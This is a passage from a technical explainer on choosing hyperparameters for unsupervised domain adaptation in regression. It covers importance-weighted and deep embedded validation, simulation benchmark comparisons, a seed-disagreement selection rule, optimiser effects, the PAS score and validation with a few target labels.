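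In practice, the weights have to be estimated too. A domain classifier trained on equal numbers of source and target inputs provides them, because its ideal output $c^*(x)$ satisfies

$$\frac{c^*(x)}{1-c^*(x)}=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

When the domains are far apart, $c$ is almost zero for every source point. Changing it from 0.001 to 0.01 hardly affects the classifier's loss but makes the weight ten times larger. The identity does not hold in the simulation benchmark, because the source and target parameter ranges do not overlap. A smooth classifier will still tend to give the largest weights to the source runs nearest the target range, which may be why the method is sometimes useful.

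### Deep embedded validation

Deep embedded validation, which You and colleagues proposed in 2019, changes this procedure in two ways. It computes the weights from the encoder's features instead of the inputs, and it corrects for chance variation in the weights. The average weight over the whole source distribution is exactly 1. If the average in a validation sample is lower, the sample probably contains too few of the points that resemble the target. With $w_i$ for the weights and $\ell_i$ for the losses, the estimate is

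$$\hat R=\overline{w\ell}-\kappa\left(\overline{w}-1\right),\qquad \kappa=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w\ell,w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}$$

where the bars denote averages over the sample. In the first three-point example, a sample of ten source points might contain input 1 six times, input 2 three times and input 3 once. The average weight is then 0.79, and the weighted loss of model A is 0.284, far below the true 0.48. The value of $\kappa$ is 0.87, so the correction adds $0.87\times0.21$ and the estimate becomes 0.467.

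Using features helps because source and target features may overlap even if the inputs do not. But the identity then requires features to relate to the output in the same way in both domains, and alignment can break that relation. In the earlier example with $y=x^2$, one encoder subtracted 1 from every target input and matched the source features exactly. All the weights are then 1 and the source error is zero, so deep embedded validation estimates a target error of zero, while the true error is 4.33. The rule is therefore least reliable when the encoder aligns the wrong points perfectly, which is the failure that matters most in a new input region.

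### How the rules compared in simulations

Setinek and colleagues compared three rules that need no target labels: lowest source error, importance-weighted validation and deep embedded validation. They also selected models by average target error, which shows roughly how well a perfect rule could do. The table gives PointNet's target error with DANN for stress (MPa) in the first three simulations and temperature (K) in the heatsinks.

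| Simulation | No adaptation | Source error | Deep embedded | Importance-weighted | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 11.25 | 23.06 | 58.72 | 10.09 | 10.09 |
| Sheet metal forming | 11.78 | 62.08 | 10.15 | 11.40 | 9.69 |
| Electric motor | 12.11 | 19.72 | 21.77 | 21.84 | 12.04 |
| Heatsink | 12.93 | 14.16 | 13.94 | 13.05 | 14.36 |

Importance weighting was the safest of the three methods, but it failed on the motor. On the heatsinks, even choosing the adaptation strength with target labels made the temperature error worse, because this minimised the average error over all predicted quantities.

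The other networks show the same pattern. Excluding GraphSAGE on sheet metal forming, where some of the selected DANN runs failed badly, there are 12 combinations of network and simulation. DANN had a lower stress or temperature error than no adaptation in nine of them when $\lambda$ was chosen with target labels, four with importance weighting, one with deep embedded validation and none with source error. Much of DANN's poor record in this benchmark therefore comes from choosing $\lambda$ badly. The count of nine somewhat overstates DANN's advantage, though, because some margins are tiny and picking the lowest of several noisy target errors favours lucky runs.

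Deep embedded validation failed consistently on hot rolling. With PointNet, it led to average target errors between 1.45 and 1.58 for DANN, CMD and DARE-GRAM, more than six times the errors with target labels. The standard deviation between seeds was below 0.05 in each case, so the high errors did not come from a single bad run. The rule may have favoured models with well-matched features and wrong predictions, as in the $x^2$ example, but the benchmark does not test this explanation.

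CORAL was often less sensitive than DANN to how the adaptation strength was chosen. For Transolver on the motor, CORAL's stress error was between 2.37 and 2.39 with all three label-free rules and 2.32 with target labels. DANN's ranged from 3.38 to 4.44 with the label-free rules and was 2.75 with target labels. CORAL's lower sensitivity also explains why source error, a poor rule for DANN, was part of the best label-free combination for six of the 13 pairs of network and simulation. Five of those six combinations used CORAL.

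Setinek and colleagues conclude that selection arguably affects the target error as much as the adaptation itself. Without target labels, a method that tolerates a poorly chosen $\lambda$ may therefore be preferable to one that has a lower target error at its best $\lambda$.

### Deciding whether to adapt at all

Kharuk proposes a different procedure in three steps, none of which estimates the target error. The first decides whether adaptation is needed. An autoencoder trains on source inputs only. The test compares its reconstruction error on target inputs with its error on source inputs withheld from training:

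$$\rho=\frac{\text{reconstruction error on the target}}{\text{reconstruction error on held-out source inputs}}$$

The ratio was 1.0 when only the energy distribution differed, and about 20 when the pulse shape or the physics differed. A domain classifier would have detected all three shifts. The autoencoder does not detect the first because it has learned to reconstruct showers of every energy, however common each is in the target. This is useful because when only the label distribution shifts, adaptation could only do harm.

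A high ratio shows that the target inputs are unlike the source inputs, but not that alignment will help. A new range of a design parameter can produce a high ratio because the model has to extrapolate, and alignment may then pair the wrong points. A low ratio does not guarantee accuracy either, because it does not rule out conditional shift.

### Collapse and agreement between seeds

The second step removes settings at which the regressor has collapsed. Kharuk trains each setting with five random seeds and counts a run as failed if its source error is more than three times the error without adaptation. A setting is removed if more than 30% of its runs fail, which means at least two of the five. The factor of three doesn't need careful tuning, because it only has to separate normal variation from collapse. With few source labels, the check should use held-out points, since an overfitted network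 can have a low error on its training data even if its features are useless.

The third step compares the predictions of the remaining runs. For $K$ seeds, the disagreement at a given $\lambda$ is the average Wasserstein distance between the distributions of their target predictions:

$$D(\lambda)=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}W_1\left(\hat Y_T^{(i)},\hat Y_T^{(j)}\right)$$

In the air-shower tests, this disagreement was close to zero for very small $\lambda$, because every run stayed near the unadapted model. It rose to a maximum where alignment began to take effect, fell to a minimum where the runs converged on similar predictions, and rose again as training became unstable. The rule is to choose the minimum after the first maximum. For example, if the disagreements are 0.002, 0.015, 0.040, 0.010 and 0.030 for $\lambda$ of 0.001, 0.005, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, the rule selects 0.05. The disagreement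 is lower at 0.001, but only because adaptation has hardly begun there.

Kharuk chose this measure after comparing four candidates on one case, in which both the pulse shape and the physics differed. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the true error in the predicted energy distribution. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the settings in exactly the same order as the true error.

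| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| How well a new classifier separates the domains | 0.3 |
| Feature mismatch within bins of predicted energy | 0.77 |
| Stability of one model when its inputs change slightly | −0.4 to −0.7 |
| Disagreement between seeds | 1.00 |

The second measure looks promising when the ranking excludes the unadapted network, but that network had the lowest mismatch and the worst predictions. Its errors put events into the wrong bins, so the comparison within each bin was meaningless. The third measure ranks the settings backwards because a strongly biased model can be very stable.

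In every case that Kharuk studied, the rule gave a setting whose error was within 25% of the best available. That is a good result for a method without target labels, but all the cases come from one simulated benchmark with a small network and plenty of data, and the rule was designed on the same benchmark. Even a perfect choice of strength does not guarantee that adaptation helps. With physics shift and label shift together, DANN was no better than an unadapted network at any strength.

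Runs can agree and still be wrong. In the $x^2$ example, smooth encoders tend to reflect the target inputs, so every seed might produce this alignment, which has the largest error. Comparing only the distributions of predictions can also hide disagreement. If one run shifts the target inputs and another reflects them, their predictions are $(x-1)^2$ and $(2-x)^2$. These predictions have the same distribution, so $D$ is zero, although at $x=2$ the first run predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. Comparing the predictions point by point would reveal this with no extra computation.

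With few source labels, the curve may also have a different shape. Unadapted networks can disagree widely outside the training region, as the heat-flux networks did on their hardest test run. The disagreement would then start high instead of near zero, and the first maximum might not mark where alignment takes effect.

### Optimiser, warm-up and repeated runs

No selection rule helps if training is unstable at every strength. Kharuk found that the target error was three times as large with Adam, a popular optimiser, as with stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9, and that results varied more between runs with Adam. Gradient descent without momentum worked better than Adam with the opposing gradients, but converged slowly.

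Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Kharuk argues that this amplifies the conflict between the regression loss and the domain loss. If their gradients for a parameter are 1.00 and −0.98, they sum to 0.02, and ordinary gradient descent takes a proportionally small step. If the sum stays at 0.02 from step to step, Adam can take a full-sized step instead.

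Adam also weakens $\lambda$'s control over training. In the earlier numerical example, the encoder weight for the geometry code received a gradient only from the domain loss. Multiplying that gradient by 0.01 makes an ordinary gradient step 100 times smaller, but leaves Adam's step almost unchanged once its running estimate has adjusted. Parameters that affect both losses still respond to $\lambda$. The threefold difference is a reason to try momentum when training with Adam is erratic, but it comes from one benchmark and doesn't show that Adam always fails.

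Kharuk also used the schedule that Ganin and colleagues introduced, scaled so that $\lambda$ rises from zero to a final value $\lambda_{\max}$. This gives the regressor time to learn before the adversarial gradient becomes strong, and leaves $\lambda_{\max}$ as the only value to choose.

Several seeds are necessary even without the agreement rule. For PointNet with DANN on hot rolling, selection by source error gave an average target error of 0.554 with a standard deviation of 0.632 over four seeds, so a single run could have given a very low or very high error. Testing eight strengths with five seeds each takes 40 training runs, which is easy for Kharuk's network of 23,500 parameters but takes a lot of compute for a large simulation model.

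### Scores computed before adaptation

A score that predicts the outcome in advance would avoid many of these runs. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, propose one for choosing a source dataset and a pretrained encoder in classification. It averages the features of each source class to obtain a centre, then measures the distance from each target input to the nearest centre, $d_1$, and to the second nearest, $d_2$. The potential adaptability score is

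$$\mathrm{PAS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_{2i}-d_{1i}}{d_{2i}}$$

A target input at distances 0.3 and 0.5 from two source classes contributes 0.4 to the score, and one halfway between them contributes nothing. A high score means that most target inputs clearly resemble one source class.

Over four collections of image datasets, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy after adaptation. The correlation was 0.37 for MMD and −0.16 for the A-distance, both with the sign reversed so that closer domains score higher. One reason these distances predict accuracy less well is that they are the same in both directions, even though transfer can be harder in one direction than the other. With one encoder, average accuracy was 62.0% from clip art to artworks but 53.5% from artworks to clip art.

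PAS does not apply directly to regression, which has no classes. Dividing the outputs into bins would create classes, but the centres of neighbouring bins would often lie close together, so the score could be low even for features that predict the output perfectly. PAS also assumes that each target input belongs to the nearest source class, and this assumption fails when alignment pairs the wrong points. PAS cannot be used to choose $\lambda$, because the score is the same for every adaptation strength. It also requires a pretrained encoder, which usually would not be available for a table of five design parameters.

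### What 20 target labels can do

A small number of target labels allows direct validation. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the mean squared error estimated from $n$ labels has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For 20 labels this is 32%, or about 16% for the root mean squared error. That is precise enough to tell a target error of 0.224 from one of 0.554 or 1.448, which rules out the worst choices on hot rolling. The difference between 0.224 and 0.237 is too small to detect with 20 labels, but it hardly matters.

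Occasional large errors make the estimate less precise. In the heat-flux test, the relative errors had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so an average over 20 runs would have a standard error of 2.5 points, which is larger than the 1.8-point difference between the staged network and direct transfer. Testing both models on the same inputs helps because some inputs are hard for both, so much of the variation cancels in the difference between their errors.

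The same labels could be used for training instead. However, adding twenty points to several hundred source points will usually change a flexible network only a little, while a bad $\lambda$ can multiply the target error. For someone who intends to use DANN, it is therefore better to use the labels for validation first. The candidates should include $\lambda=0$ to check whether adaptation is worthwhile. If it is not, the labels can then be used for training.

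A simple correction is an exception, because 20 labels are enough to estimate one or two numbers well. For example, the adapted network for galaxy clusters predicted masses 7% too low on average, with a scatter of 7.6%. Twenty measured masses would be enough to estimate this average error to within about 1.7 percentage points. Correcting for it would remove most of the bias, which no choice of $\lambda$ is certain to do.

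Cross-validation allows the same 20 target labels to be used both for training or correcting the model and for choosing the adaptation strength. The labels are split into four groups of five, and each group tests models trained or corrected with the other 15. The final model uses all 20. This takes four times as many training runs if the labels are used to train the network, but almost no extra computation if they only set an offset. The lowest of many validation errors is likely to be too low, so a reliable estimate of the final accuracy needs further labels. All the labels should come from across the target region, because 20 points near the source boundary would lead to choosing a model that fails further out.
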